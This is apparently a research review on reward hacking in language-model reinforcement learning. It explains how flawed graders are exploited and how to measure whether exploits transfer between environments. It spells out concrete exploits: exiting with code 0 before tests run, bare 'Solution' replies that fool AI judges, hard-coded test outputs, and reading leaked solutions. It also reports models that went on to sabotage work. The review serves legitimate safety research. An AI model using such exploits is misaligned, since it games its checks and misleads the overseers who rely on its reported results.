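# Measuring exploit transfer between environments with shared and independent graders

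## Graders, exploits and the parts that environments share

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks such as writing software or doing office work, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training updates make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Graders have flaws, and a model in training sometimes finds an exploit, which is a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Most of the literature calls the use of exploits reward hacking. Exploit transfer occurs when an exploit learnt on one set of tasks reappears in others. This can happen because the tasks share the flawed part of the scoring system, so the same exploit works on all of them, or because training has made the model more likely to cheat in general. Repairing the scoring system removes the shared flaw but does not reduce any general tendency to cheat.

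The policy is the model being trained. An environment is a set of tasks, together with the tools the policy may use and the grader that scores its work. The grader includes everything that turns an output into a reward, such as tests, the code that runs them and any language model that judges the answer. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Their typical examples include a code repository with a bug to fix, where the grader runs the tests, and an imitation of Excel, where the grader compares the finished spreadsheet with a reference solution. They also warn that people use "environment" loosely, some for a single container with one task and others for a collection of many tasks. The number of environments a flaw affects therefore depends on which definition is used.

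A common method for turning scores into changes in the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, 64 in that paper, and the grader scores each one. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Training then makes the words of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Developers have since changed many of the details around this step. *OR Else* (2026), for example, replaces the update formula but keeps the comparison within the group. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model on 147 environments and for most of them used groups of 16 answers, dropping any group in which all the answers received the same score.

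Under this calculation, an exploit gets the largest advantage when honest attempts fail. Suppose a grader gives a score of 1 or 0, and 16 answers to a hard problem include fifteen honest failures and one successful exploit. The exploit gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each honest failure gets about −0.26. If eight honest answers had also succeeded, the exploit's advantage would have been only about +0.9, the same as theirs. Once all 16 answers use the exploit, their scores are identical, so the group no longer contributes to the update and nothing in that environment pushes the policy back towards honest work.

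### Two exploits

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a paper on the wider effects of training that rewards cheating, gives a simple coding example. The task is to write a function that checks whether one list contains another. The grader runs the function against a few tests, each of which raises an error if the answer is wrong. A policy can write a function that only exits the program with code 0, which conventionally signals success. The program then stops before any test finishes, so the grader detects no error and gives full reward.

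The flaw is in the harness, the code that runs a submission, collects the test results and reports the score. Quitting early requires no knowledge of the task, so the same line of code would work under any harness that treats exit code 0 as a pass. The other exploit in *Shallow Beliefs* is less portable because the policy recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, which differ for every task. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues report a similar difference in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. During a training run at OpenAI, quitting early affected nearly every training environment, while other exploits, such as decompiling a leftover file that held the solution, worked only on particular problems.

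An AI judge is a language model that grades answers. It usually receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and replies yes or no. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an exploit that the researchers found when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no solution following. The judge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct. When the researchers tested it separately on a collection of general questions, it accepted the bare word "Solution" as correct 69.2% of the time. Because the word doesn't depend on the question, this exploit, like the early exit, can transfer between environments.

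### What two graders can have in common

When the answer is a program, the harness is probably the part that environments share, since many can import the same code. It usually runs submissions inside a sandbox, a closed-off computer for untrusted programs, which can itself fail. Zarov and colleagues had a family of environments in which the policy had to build a system from scratch in a specified language. One submission was supposed to be a server written in Rust but only started a server written in Python. The jail that should have prevented this could not start under the sandbox's settings, so the grader ran the submission without it and gave no warning. Any environment with the same sandbox and fallback would have had the same vulnerability.

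Environments can also share a test generator. For a task that called for a C compiler, Zarov and colleagues made new test programs from old ones by renaming variables and changing the spacing. One agent used an existing compiler to compute the correct outputs in advance and stored them in a table, indexed by the program text with names and spacing removed. The table matched all 518 altered programs, and the agent's submission scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest submission. The stored outputs would be useless in other environments, but the method of building the table would defeat any environment whose tests came from the same generator.

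Developers also produce tasks in bulk from a template, such as one that turns a bug fix in a public repository into a coding task. If the template copies the repository's whole history, the task includes the official fix. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, two open collections of such tasks, had this flaw when Zarov and colleagues used them. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes the same kind of leak in two training environments and two benchmarks, where models looked up the fix in the history or copied working code from a forgotten folder.

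Environments that use AI judges can share the judge model, the judge prompt and the rubric, which is the list of criteria the judge scores by. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for the environment library OpenEnv, explains that developers used to copy and paste reward code between environments, and it offers ready-made components instead. The library's judge consists of a connection to a language model, a prompt template and a rule for extracting the score from the reply. One toy component in the tutorial gives full marks to any message between 5 and 20 characters long, so the same ten random letters would earn full marks in every environment that imported it. The prompt matters separately from the model. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out of the judge's prompt made the judge much harder to fool with empty openings.

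The remaining shared part is access to a reference answer. Many graders contain one, and some leak it. In *Avalon-M1*, 60 of the 147 environments returned the reference to the policy in some form, through feedback, attached data or error messages. One of them, SWE-rebench V2, listed the hidden tests by name after every failed submission.

Graders have many parts, so two graders usually share some but not all of them. Zarov and colleagues used one language model, GLM-5.2, to grade every task with a rubric, and ran their environments behind a common interface, so a finance task and a biology task could have different rubrics but the same judge and surrounding software. Graders with different judges can also share parts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) compares several judges but uses the same rule to extract the answer for all of them. The rule takes the contents of the last box in the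 response, or the last 1,000 characters if there is no box, and an exploit aimed at it would still work after a change of judge.

A grader trained on another grader's verdicts does not always inherit its flaws, and this kind of link is harder to see than shared code. One of the judges that Zhao and colleagues tested was trained on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that broke in their training run. On the same general questions, it accepted "Solution" 0.0% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted it 69.2% of the time. Calling graders "independent" can therefore only mean that they have no known part in common, and a common part matters only if the exploit works through it. If two environments use the same judge but different harnesses, they count as shared for "Solution" and independent for the early exit.

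The sixty leaks in *Avalon-M1* ran through different channels, so they are not one common flaw. A policy that has learnt to read hidden test names in its feedback has not thereby learnt to provoke a revealing error message. The same audit also describes environments that graded a submission again when the policy handed it in repeatedly. A single change to the shared development kit, a latch for each session, fixed this, and 48 environments adopted the version that contained it. This is much closer to a common flaw in the strict sense, although the number of environments that adopted the fix doesn't show how many the policy had exploited.

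### One hundred flaws or one

Two hypothetical training mixes each contain one hundred environments. In the mix with unrelated flaws, each grader has a different weakness, and an exploit that works on one fails on the other ninety-nine. In the mix with a common flaw, all the graders run the same harness, and the early exit works on every one. Someone who inspected the environments one at a time would report the same result for both mixes, that each of the hundred graders has one working exploit.

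Training would go very differently in the two cases. Suppose each update draws 200 prompts, the starting figure in *Avalon-M1*, evenly from all the environments. If the flaws are unrelated, a given exploit can earn reward on about two of those prompts. It earns nothing on the other 198, and its advantage is negative wherever some honest answers succeed, so training tends to remove it from the environments where it doesn't work. If the environments share a flaw, the exploit can earn reward on all 200 prompts, and no environment trains the model away from it.

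Sampling environments evenly is a simplification. Zarov and colleagues sampled an environment more often while its scores were changing. A newly found exploit changes scores quickly, so this type of sampler could for a time train the policy more often on the environment it had learnt to exploit.

The mix of unrelated flaws can also be riskier in some respects. The policy has a hundred different exploits to stumble on, and developers have a hundred flaws to fix instead of one. Being rewarded for exploiting many small flaws might also teach the policy to look for flaws in general, and its cheating would then spread even if the environments shared nothing. Cheating in all hundred environments is therefore ambiguous evidence. Interpreting it requires knowing how often the policy tries an exploit, how often the grader rewards the attempt, and, for a real mix, how much of the grading error is common-mode,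 meaning that a single cause affects many environments at once.

The standard formal definition of reward hacking does not reach this far. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and a proxy, which is what training uses. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under one of the two and J₂(π) for what it earns under the other. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies and a given environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

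J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A true reward and a proxy form a hackable pair if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, even though its true reward is 1 rather than 2, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), paraphrases the definition as optimisation of a proxy that lowers true performance. The original definition is broader because it requires only that a reversal exist, whether or not training would ever lead from one policy to the other.

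This definition of hackability covers almost every pair of rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policy set contains every policy, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when one of them is constant. By this standard, all one hundred environments in each imagined mix are hackable. Treating each mix as a single large environment, with a random draw deciding the task, does not distinguish the mixes either, because both are still hackable.

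A later definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024), uses an existing policy for comparison, such as the way people typically drive. A proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the existing policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the 2022 one. *Correlated Proxies* considers the correlation between the proxy and the true reward within one environment. The two mixes differ in the correlation between grader errors in different environments, which neither definition includes.

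## The comparison that separates a shared flaw from a readiness to cheat

To find out why a policy cheats in many environments, a researcher can have it learn an exploit in one environment (the source) and then look for cheating in others (the targets). The policy learns the exploit either by stumbling on it or by imitating demonstrations. Two properties of a target matter, how closely its tasks resemble the source tasks and whether its grader contains the part that the exploit defeats, and combining them gives four kinds of target. The table gives an example of each for a source environment with coding problems and a harness that treats exit code 0 as a pass.

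| | Shared grader | Independent grader |
|---|---|---|
| Similar task | New coding problems, run by the same harness | The same new problems, run by a harness that requires a report from every test |
| Dissimilar task | Scripts that build spreadsheets, run by the same harness | The same scripts, with a separate program comparing the finished spreadsheet with a reference |

Only the grader changes within each row. A policy that has learnt only the early exit should collect undeserved reward in the left column and none in the right. A policy that has become generally more likely to cheat should also cheat in the right column, using whatever exploits those graders allow. Training can have both effects on the same policy, so the design has to measure the size of each.

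The researcher runs three models on every target. The exposed model trained in the source environment with the flawed grader. The control started from the same model and had the same tasks and the same number of updates, but its reward was sound, so the exploit earned nothing. The untrained model had no reinforcement learning at all. Write E(t, g) for a model's exploit rate on task t under grader g. The transfer effect is

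T(t, g) = E_exposed(t, g) − E_control(t, g),

and the grader-sharing effect, with the task held fixed, is

S(t) = T(t, shared) − T(t, independent).

Subtracting the control matters because some targets tempt any trained model more than others do. Without it, S would include that difference in temptation.

Many studies compare the exposed model only with the untrained one, which mixes the effect of the exploit with the effect of reinforcement learning itself. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on an arithmetic puzzle that a model could solve honestly or pass by rewriting the test file, then measured how often the models cheated on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the HumanEval cheating rate rose from 3% before training to 38% after. When they cut the reward for cheating during reinforcement learning, the rate after training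 was as low as 15%. With that penalised model as a rough control, the transfer effect is 23 percentage points, rather than the 35 found by comparing with the untrained model. The control is rough because even the heaviest penalty left a quarter of the reward for cheating in place, and because both models had earlier been trained to imitate answers, about 1.2% of which cheated.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, report transfer in both directions between two quite different kinds of cheating. A policy trained to game coding tests became more sycophantic, giving up correct answers more often when a user disagreed. Its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% before reinforcement learning to 58.7% after. Training on sycophancy raised test gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. These are large changes, but the comparison lacks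 a control policy trained with a sound reward, and the experiment didn't vary how much the graders had in common.

Comparison with the untrained model is still useful because it can show that an apparent exploit is a mistake the model made before training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks with the same seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a training run). One copy earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing roughly a hundred extra tests per task. On held-out problems, the two ended 0.20 points apart. The weak tests rewarded wrong programs, but the untrained model already wrote the same ones, and their share did not grow over 400 training steps. Zhang cautiously interprets this as training selecting errors the model already made.

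### Attempts and rewards

The exploit rate can mean two things. The attempt rate, a, is the share of outputs in which the policy tries the exploit. The acceptance rate, c, is the share of those attempts that the grader rewards. The share of all outputs that are rewarded exploits is therefore

r = a × c.

In an invented example, a policy tries the exploit in 60% of its outputs under the shared grader, which accepts 90% of the attempts, so the rate of rewarded exploits is r = 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. Under the independent grader, the policy tries the exploit in 50% of its outputs and the grader accepts 10% of the attempts, so r = 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05. The rate of rewarded exploits falls by 49 percentage points, but the attempt rate falls by only 10. The policy still tries to cheat in half its outputs, yet a researcher who counted only successes would conclude that the cheating had not transferred.

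The 49 points can be divided exactly. For two targets, the difference in r equals the average attempt rate times the difference in acceptance, plus the average acceptance rate times the difference in attempts:

0.55 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.44 + 0.05 = 0.49.

So 44 of the 49 points come from the graders and 5 from the policy. Accounting for the control changes the figures a little. If the control tried the exploit in 5% of outputs under either grader, the effect of sharing a grader would still be 10 points for attempts but 45 for rewarded exploits.

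If the policy can't tell which grader will score it and isn't trained on reward from the target environment, the choice of grader cannot affect its attempts. Any true gap in attempts must then come from something the policy sees, such as a familiar file name or error message. But the gap in rewarded exploits can be large even if the policy behaves identically in every environment. Once training continues in the target environment, the two gaps become linked, because accepted attempts become more frequent and rejected ones usually disappear.

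Published measures differ in which of these quantities they capture. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) splits the accepted answers into a correct part, p_G, and a hacked part, p_H, and reports the hacked share q = p_H / (p_G + p_H). The hacked part p_H corresponds to r, with attempts and acceptance already multiplied together. The share q also depends on honest success, so it can differ between tasks where rewarded exploits are equally common. For example, if rewarded exploits make up 10% of outputs on both an easy task and a hard one, and honest successes make up 40% on the easy task and 10% on the hard one, q is 20% on the easy task and 50% on the hard one.

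Khalifa and colleagues divide by passing answers only, because otherwise a model that fails every visible test would get a hacking rate of zero and look resistant to cheating when it is merely weak. That is a fair objection to counting rewarded exploits among all outputs. Counting attempted exploits, whether or not they succeed, avoids the same problem and keeps the failed answers, which can also contain cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents files with visible tests. Claude Code hard-coded answers on three of 145 clearly specified problems, and at least two of those submissions failed even the visible tests.

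A count of attempts needs a definition that does not rely on the reward. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides one for a loophole that lets the policy write the function meant to test its code. It counts a hack if the policy's test function passes incorrect code, or if the function is harmful, for example because it would approve a placeholder that always returns 0. The second condition applies even when the submitted code is correct, so a policy that solves the problem and also rigs the test counts as having attempted a hack.

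### What may transfer

The narrowest possibility is that the policy repeats the same exploit, such as the early exit, in each new environment. It may also produce a new exploit of the same type. In *Countdown-Code*, the policy that had imitated cheating examples passed the puzzle almost entirely by overriding the checking function. On HumanEval, the cheating that Khalifa and colleagues counted was hard-coding the expected outputs of the visible tests. Both exploits defeat tests, but they share no code. The broadest possibility is that the policy has learnt to search for whatever a grader will reward.

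If the model has learned an exploit that works only through the part the graders share, rewarded exploits should be much more common with a shared grader than with an independent one. If the model searches for any flaw it can exploit, the difference should be small, provided that the independent grader has another flaw about as easy to find. If the independent grader has no flaw, the search earns no reward and can be detected only from the model's attempts.

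A change of exploit after a change of grader doesn't necessarily show that the model searched for a new one. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model with a test harness that had three known flaws. After about 180 steps they copied the model and continued training with two of the three flaws patched, a different pair in each copy. Within 60 steps the remaining exploit accounted for 85–91% of the cheating in each copy. The copies clearly followed the reward, but all three exploits had been available from the start, so they may have been switching between exploits they already knew.

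A test of the general tendency should leave out the trained exploit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing what a model believes about its grader. It fine-tunes two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader prefers one behaviour and the users or developers prefer another, and in the other set the preferences are swapped. The preference can be trivial, such as a style of writing loops. If the copies' behaviour then differs in the direction of the grader's described preferences, the model is following the grader rather than repeating a habit. The average shift towards the grader was 33 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to cheat on tests. This is good evidence that training can change something broader than a single exploit, at least when it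 aims at cheating.

A single target exploit would be a poor measure of a model's general search for exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted several kinds of exploit in text games and found that a model's rate on one was weak evidence of its rate on another. Grok-4.1-fast opened a hidden solution file in 56.3% of trials (each a run of three games) but never tampered with its opponent's instructions. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's leaked instructions in 60% of trials and opened the solution file in 10%. A researcher who tested only one exploit could have called the same model a frequent cheat or an honest player, depending on which exploit they chose.

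### Rates and speed of learning

The simplest outcome is the exploit rate on the target without further training. A policy can have a low rate and still quickly take up an exploit once it is rewarded, so the number of further training steps it needs is a separate outcome. In another branch of their experiment, Beigi, Jin and Huang switched the cheating model to a sound reward for 80 steps, and its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%. When they restored the flawed reward, the hack rate climbed back to 25% in 22 steps, whereas the original run had needed 164 steps to reach that level.

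That result concerns relearning in the same environment, and the comparison lacks one control. By the time cheating returned, the model had also practiced on coding problems for about 260 steps. The missing control is a model that gets the same practice under a sound reward before switching to the flawed one. Comparing the two models would show how much of the speed came from having cheated before.

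How quickly a model learns to hack is harder to compare across targets than how often it hacks. If the independent grader rejects the source exploit, further training will suppress it there, however strong the habit was. The researcher has to plant a different exploit that earns reward and is equally easy to find in each target, then measure how long the exposed model and the control take to adopt it. The training settings must match too. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks, and found that the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt could all change it. They also found that a higher hacking rate at the start did not reliably mean an earlier onset.

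### Confounds

In real training mixes, task similarity and grader sharing tend to occur together, because environments made from one template inherit both its tasks and its harness. To separate them, an experimenter can attach two graders to the same tasks. The coding tasks Zhang used show that this is practical. Each has an original and an extra set of tests, and for 313 of the 378 tasks the two sets share no tests. However, if one harness ran both sets, the early exit could still work under either.

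*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) uses a similar design for prompt optimisation, where the model's weights stay fixed. The experiment changes the grader while keeping the data, model and budget the same, rescores every result with one held-out grader, and tests on topics not used in the optimisation. Differences between graders therefore can't come from the topics or the final scoring. Gaming appeared with the weaker graders.

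Tasks can also differ in difficulty. Roth and colleagues made their games harder in steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and most models cheated more as the difficulty rose. A dissimilar target could therefore show more cheating only because it is harder. Matching the targets by the control's honest success rate removes most of this effect.

Training also changes what a model can do. A policy that has become a better programmer may write an exploit that it would previously have got wrong, or it may solve the task without one. The control accounts for this as long as it improves about as much as the exposed model, which the researcher should check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check within each run. It takes the criteria that the training judge newly marks as satisfied and measures the share that a reference panel rejects. With GPT-OSS-120B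 as the training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and showed no upward trend. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, rewards rose rapidly while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off.

Unequal opportunities to cheat can look like an effect of sharing a grader. In *EvilGenie*, 9 problems have tests that accept only one of several valid answers, sometimes an arbitrary one, so an honest solution will almost certainly fail. OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded answers on 4 of these 9 problems and on 1 of the 145 unambiguous ones, although nobody had trained it differently for the two groups. If such flawed tests were more common under one grader than the other, cheating rates would differ even without transfer.

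Planting the same exploit in every target makes the opportunities to cheat more equal. Roth and colleagues put a hidden solution file in a simulated file system and record a hack whenever the model reads it. This detects the attempt directly, without relying on the grader that awards the reward. But a planted file may be easier to notice than the flaws in real graders, so the absolute rate of hacking it is weak evidence about ordinary training.

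The choice of cheating detector can distort the comparison. Suppose, in the invented example, that the researcher uses each target's own grader to detect exploits and counts only the attempts it rejects. The measured rate is then 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 under the shared grader and 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 under the independent one. The policy actually cheats slightly more often under the shared grader, but its measured rate is more than seven times as high under the independent one. Using the shared grader as the detector for both targets would be no better, because it would miss 90% of the attempts on each and make cheating look rare.

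Held-out tests reduce this problem only if they differ enough from the tests that determine the reward. Gabor and colleagues held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, but three of Claude Code's partial solutions still passed both the visible and the hidden tests because the original set covered the problem poorly. Stronger tests can also reject correct programs. Zhang examined 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and, using written rules checked by people, confirmed only 47.57% as wrong.

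An AI judge can serve as the detector if it is not also the grader. The monitor in *Countdown-Code* agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That may be accurate enough to detect a rise of 35 points, but it is less reassuring for a rise of 10 points. People should check a sample of answers from all four kinds of target, including answers the detector cleared, because if the detector's error rate varies with the grader, subtracting the control will not remove the error.

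### Seeds and environments as the unit of analysis

Sampling ten thousand answers from one trained model measures that model precisely but gives almost no information about what another training run would have produced. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on multiplication with ten different seeds. In the condition where every problem accepted the same wrong answer, the final share of rewarded answers that were wrong ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 across the ten runs, with a mean of 0.16. Sampling more answers per run could not have reduced this spread, because the model was small enough for them to compute the probability of every possible answer directly.

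The standard deviation of those ten results is about 16 points. With five seeds, the standard error of the mean would be about 7 points, so a 10-point gap between two separately trained groups would be very hard to distinguish from noise. Larger models may not vary as much, but Deng and colleagues found considerable variation in 4-billion-parameter models. They split ten runs of each training recipe into two groups of five and used one group's median onset to predict the other's, with an average error of 23.5%.

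To measure the grader-sharing effect, the researcher can test the same trained model with both graders. Computing the difference for each seed and then averaging over seeds removes the variation in how prone each run is to cheating in general. The transfer effect compares separate runs, the exposed model and the control, so this method can't remove that variation, although matching their seeds may help somewhat.

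Answers within one long episode are not independent either. Roth and colleagues let models play ten games in a row with memory of the earlier ones, and a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Twenty such episodes contain 200 games but provide only 20 observations for estimating how often cheating starts.

For a claim about graders in general, the unit of analysis is the environment. Testing one shared and one independent target with fifty seeds can show what happens with those two graders, but the independent one might have unusually clear error messages or an unusually strict parser. Attributing the difference to sharing requires several targets of each kind, and environments that run the same harness should count as one cluster.

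### How close existing experiments come

No published experiment appears to fill all four cells. Wang and colleagues' survey lists transfer between tasks and changes of evaluator as separate strands of research, and the experiments divide in much the same way. *Countdown-Code* moves the policy to new tasks but has no matched pair of shared and independent graders there. Beigi, Jin and Huang change the grader on the same kind of task and continue training. Zhang uses two sets of tests with a proper control, but studies how weak tests affect training and does not start from an exploit learnt elsewhere.

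*Wrong the Same Way* comes closest to manipulating the shared flaw directly. Li and colleagues used 64 multiplication problems, and for each the grader accepted the right answer and exactly one wrong answer. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the grader's false-positive rate (the fraction of wrong answers it accepts) constant. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of rewarded answers on average. Afterwards, they made up 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer and 16.0% when all the problems shared one. When every problem had separate parameters, so that learning on one could not affect another, this percentage no longer depended on how many problems shared a wrong answer.

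In every setting where training converged, a larger share of the rewarded answers was wrong when more problems shared a flaw, which fits the earlier argument about the two hypothetical mixes. Whether that share ended above or below its starting value depended on the learning rate. When all 64 problems shared a flaw, it rose by about 3 points at one learning rate and by 60 at a rate three times higher.

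The experiment doesn't separate a shared flaw from a readiness to cheat, because its model can only make particular two-digit answers more or less likely and so can't become readier to cheat. All the problems are also of one kind. Li and colleagues varied the amount of sharing within the training mix, but they didn't then move the trained model to a new task under a shared or an independent grader.

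## Producing the first exploit

Researchers can get an exploit into the source policy by training on a flawed grader and waiting for the policy to find the flaw, asking for the exploit in the prompt, describing it in training documents, or demonstrating it in fine-tuning data. The choice affects what they can conclude from later cheating in a target environment.

### Waiting for the policy to find it

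Many models never find the flaw. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit, but two Qwen 3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to cheat very slowly, if at all. Some of the apparent cheats were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that weak tests had missed.

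Other models need less help. Two of the eight that Khalifa and colleagues trained on the arithmetic puzzle found an exploit unaided. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov had more success with GPT-OSS 120b than with Kimi K2.5, which was less prone to cheat at the start.

Letting the policy discover an exploit itself is the method closest to ordinary training, so transfer from that exploit is good evidence about what ordinary training does. But the researcher can't choose the exploit, and the experiment includes only the models that find one. If two models in eight find one, a high transfer rate may hold only for models that learn to cheat easily. Subtracting a control's rate doesn't show what the other six would have done if they had learnt the exploit.

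It also matters when the researcher stops source training. Beigi, Jin and Huang followed one coding model on a sorting task. By step 40, the model was submitting an object that compares equal to anything, and in its written reasoning it treated this as a valid solution. At step 140 it submitted the same kind of object, but acknowledged in its reasoning that nothing had been sorted and that the tests would pass anyway. The two checkpoints look the same if the researcher only counts exploits, though they could plausibly behave differently in a new environment. The model's answers to direct questions about correctness, the grader and possible exploits also changed before its hack rate rose, and they helped predict later cheating. A checkpoint with little visible cheating is therefore a poor substitute for a control trained with a sound reward.

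The reward curve also cannot confirm that the model has learned an exploit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves this for a grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The record of prompts, answers and verdicts has the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, because training never uses the actual correctness of an accepted answer. The researcher therefore needs a reference check, a stronger measure of correctness that is never used as reward.

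### Asking for it in the prompt

EleutherAI's Qwen models did learn to cheat when the prompt told them to look for exploits. Describing exploits in the prompt may be enough. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute gave four open models a system prompt that explained three exploits and asked them not to use any. All four learned to cheat under most of the training settings. The researchers also compared six additions to the prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model. It learned the exploits under all six, and soonest when the prompt asked for them.

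Prompting lets the researcher choose the exploit and avoid a long wait, but the cheating may then depend on the prompt. When Khalifa and colleagues trained a model with an instruction to exploit the loophole, removing the instruction for testing nearly eliminated the cheating. A source policy trained this way and tested without the instruction might therefore show no transfer, even to a target with the same harness. Keeping the instruction in the target prompt avoids this problem, but the test then partly measures instruction-following.

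Cheating in the target environment is more informative if it continues after the instruction is removed, because the policy is no longer just following it. The control still has to be trained with the same prompt. Golechha and colleagues ran a suitable control, using identical reinforcement learning in environments where the exploits were disabled.

### Describing it in documents

A researcher can also train the description into the model. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a model trains on invented news articles, research papers and blog posts that describe the exploits as facts about the world. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) used this method, and prompts as an alternative. According to Golechha and colleagues, the model first learned about the exploits and then went through reinforcement learning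 on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The exploits were the early exit, an object that equals everything, and a configuration file that changes the test report to "passed". According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get its Claude models to reach such exploits without documents or prompts. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users.

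Training on documents about an exploit seems to teach models what the exploit is much more effectively than it teaches them to use it. Golechha and colleagues trained their models on roughly 70,000 documents. When asked general questions about reward hacking, these models mentioned the specific exploits 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for models without the documents. On coding tasks with no hints, the trained models almost never used the exploits. During reinforcement learning, the two Olmo 3 models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not. All four learned to cheat when the prompt also described the exploits.

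An earlier Anthropic experiment found a similarly weak effect on serious cheating. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used documents that portrayed Claude as prone to reward hacking but contained no demonstrations. The share of coding answers that tried to overwrite the test function rose from 0.02% to 0.09%, and realistic further training brought it back to about zero. Milder hacking, such as exaggerating a product's merits, increased more, with a Haiku model's rate on invented office-style tasks rising from 4.1% to 7.2%.

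The policy carries what it read about an exploit into every environment. If it later uses the early exit in a target environment, it may be applying only what it learned from the documents, not anything it learned in the source environment. The control policy must therefore read the same documents and then train with a sound reward. Some evidence supports this precaution. In two of the four models that Golechha and colleagues tested, the documents alone raised a combined misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, although MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such rise.

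Transfer studies could also use a comparison from Hu and colleagues, who wrote a second set of documents with a similar vocabulary in which Claude never hacks its reward. With these documents, the Haiku model's rate on the office-style tasks fell to 2.9%. The two sets changed behaviour in opposite directions, so the effect came from what the documents claimed and not simply from reading about reward hacking.

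### Demonstrating it in fine-tuning data

Demonstrations increase the tendency to cheat more directly, and a small share of them can be enough. In *Countdown-Code*, fine-tuning data with 1.2% cheating examples led several models that had not found the exploit themselves to adopt it during reinforcement learning. Demonstrations also let the researcher choose the exploit, because the policy starts by imitating the one it was shown.

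Training a model to imitate exploits poses a problem because the training can itself transfer to other exploits. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types, without any reinforcement learning. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

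If a model is fine-tuned on demonstrations of the exploit and then trained with reinforcement learning, either stage could cause it to cheat in a target environment. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, the control needs the same demonstrations followed by training with a sound reward. That comparison still can't show how the policy would have behaved if it had discovered the exploit on its own, because the demonstrations may have taught it that cheating is an expected kind of answer.

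### Exposure

Reinforcement learning won't necessarily amplify a planted exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin used demonstrations to test what determines whether it does. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with whole-number answers, using an AI judge as the only source of reward. They studied 14 patterns of worthless answer, including a lone "{", random characters, the words "Thought process:" and a bare assertion that the answer is correct.

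Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded exploits to expect per training step:

exposure = N × p × FPR,

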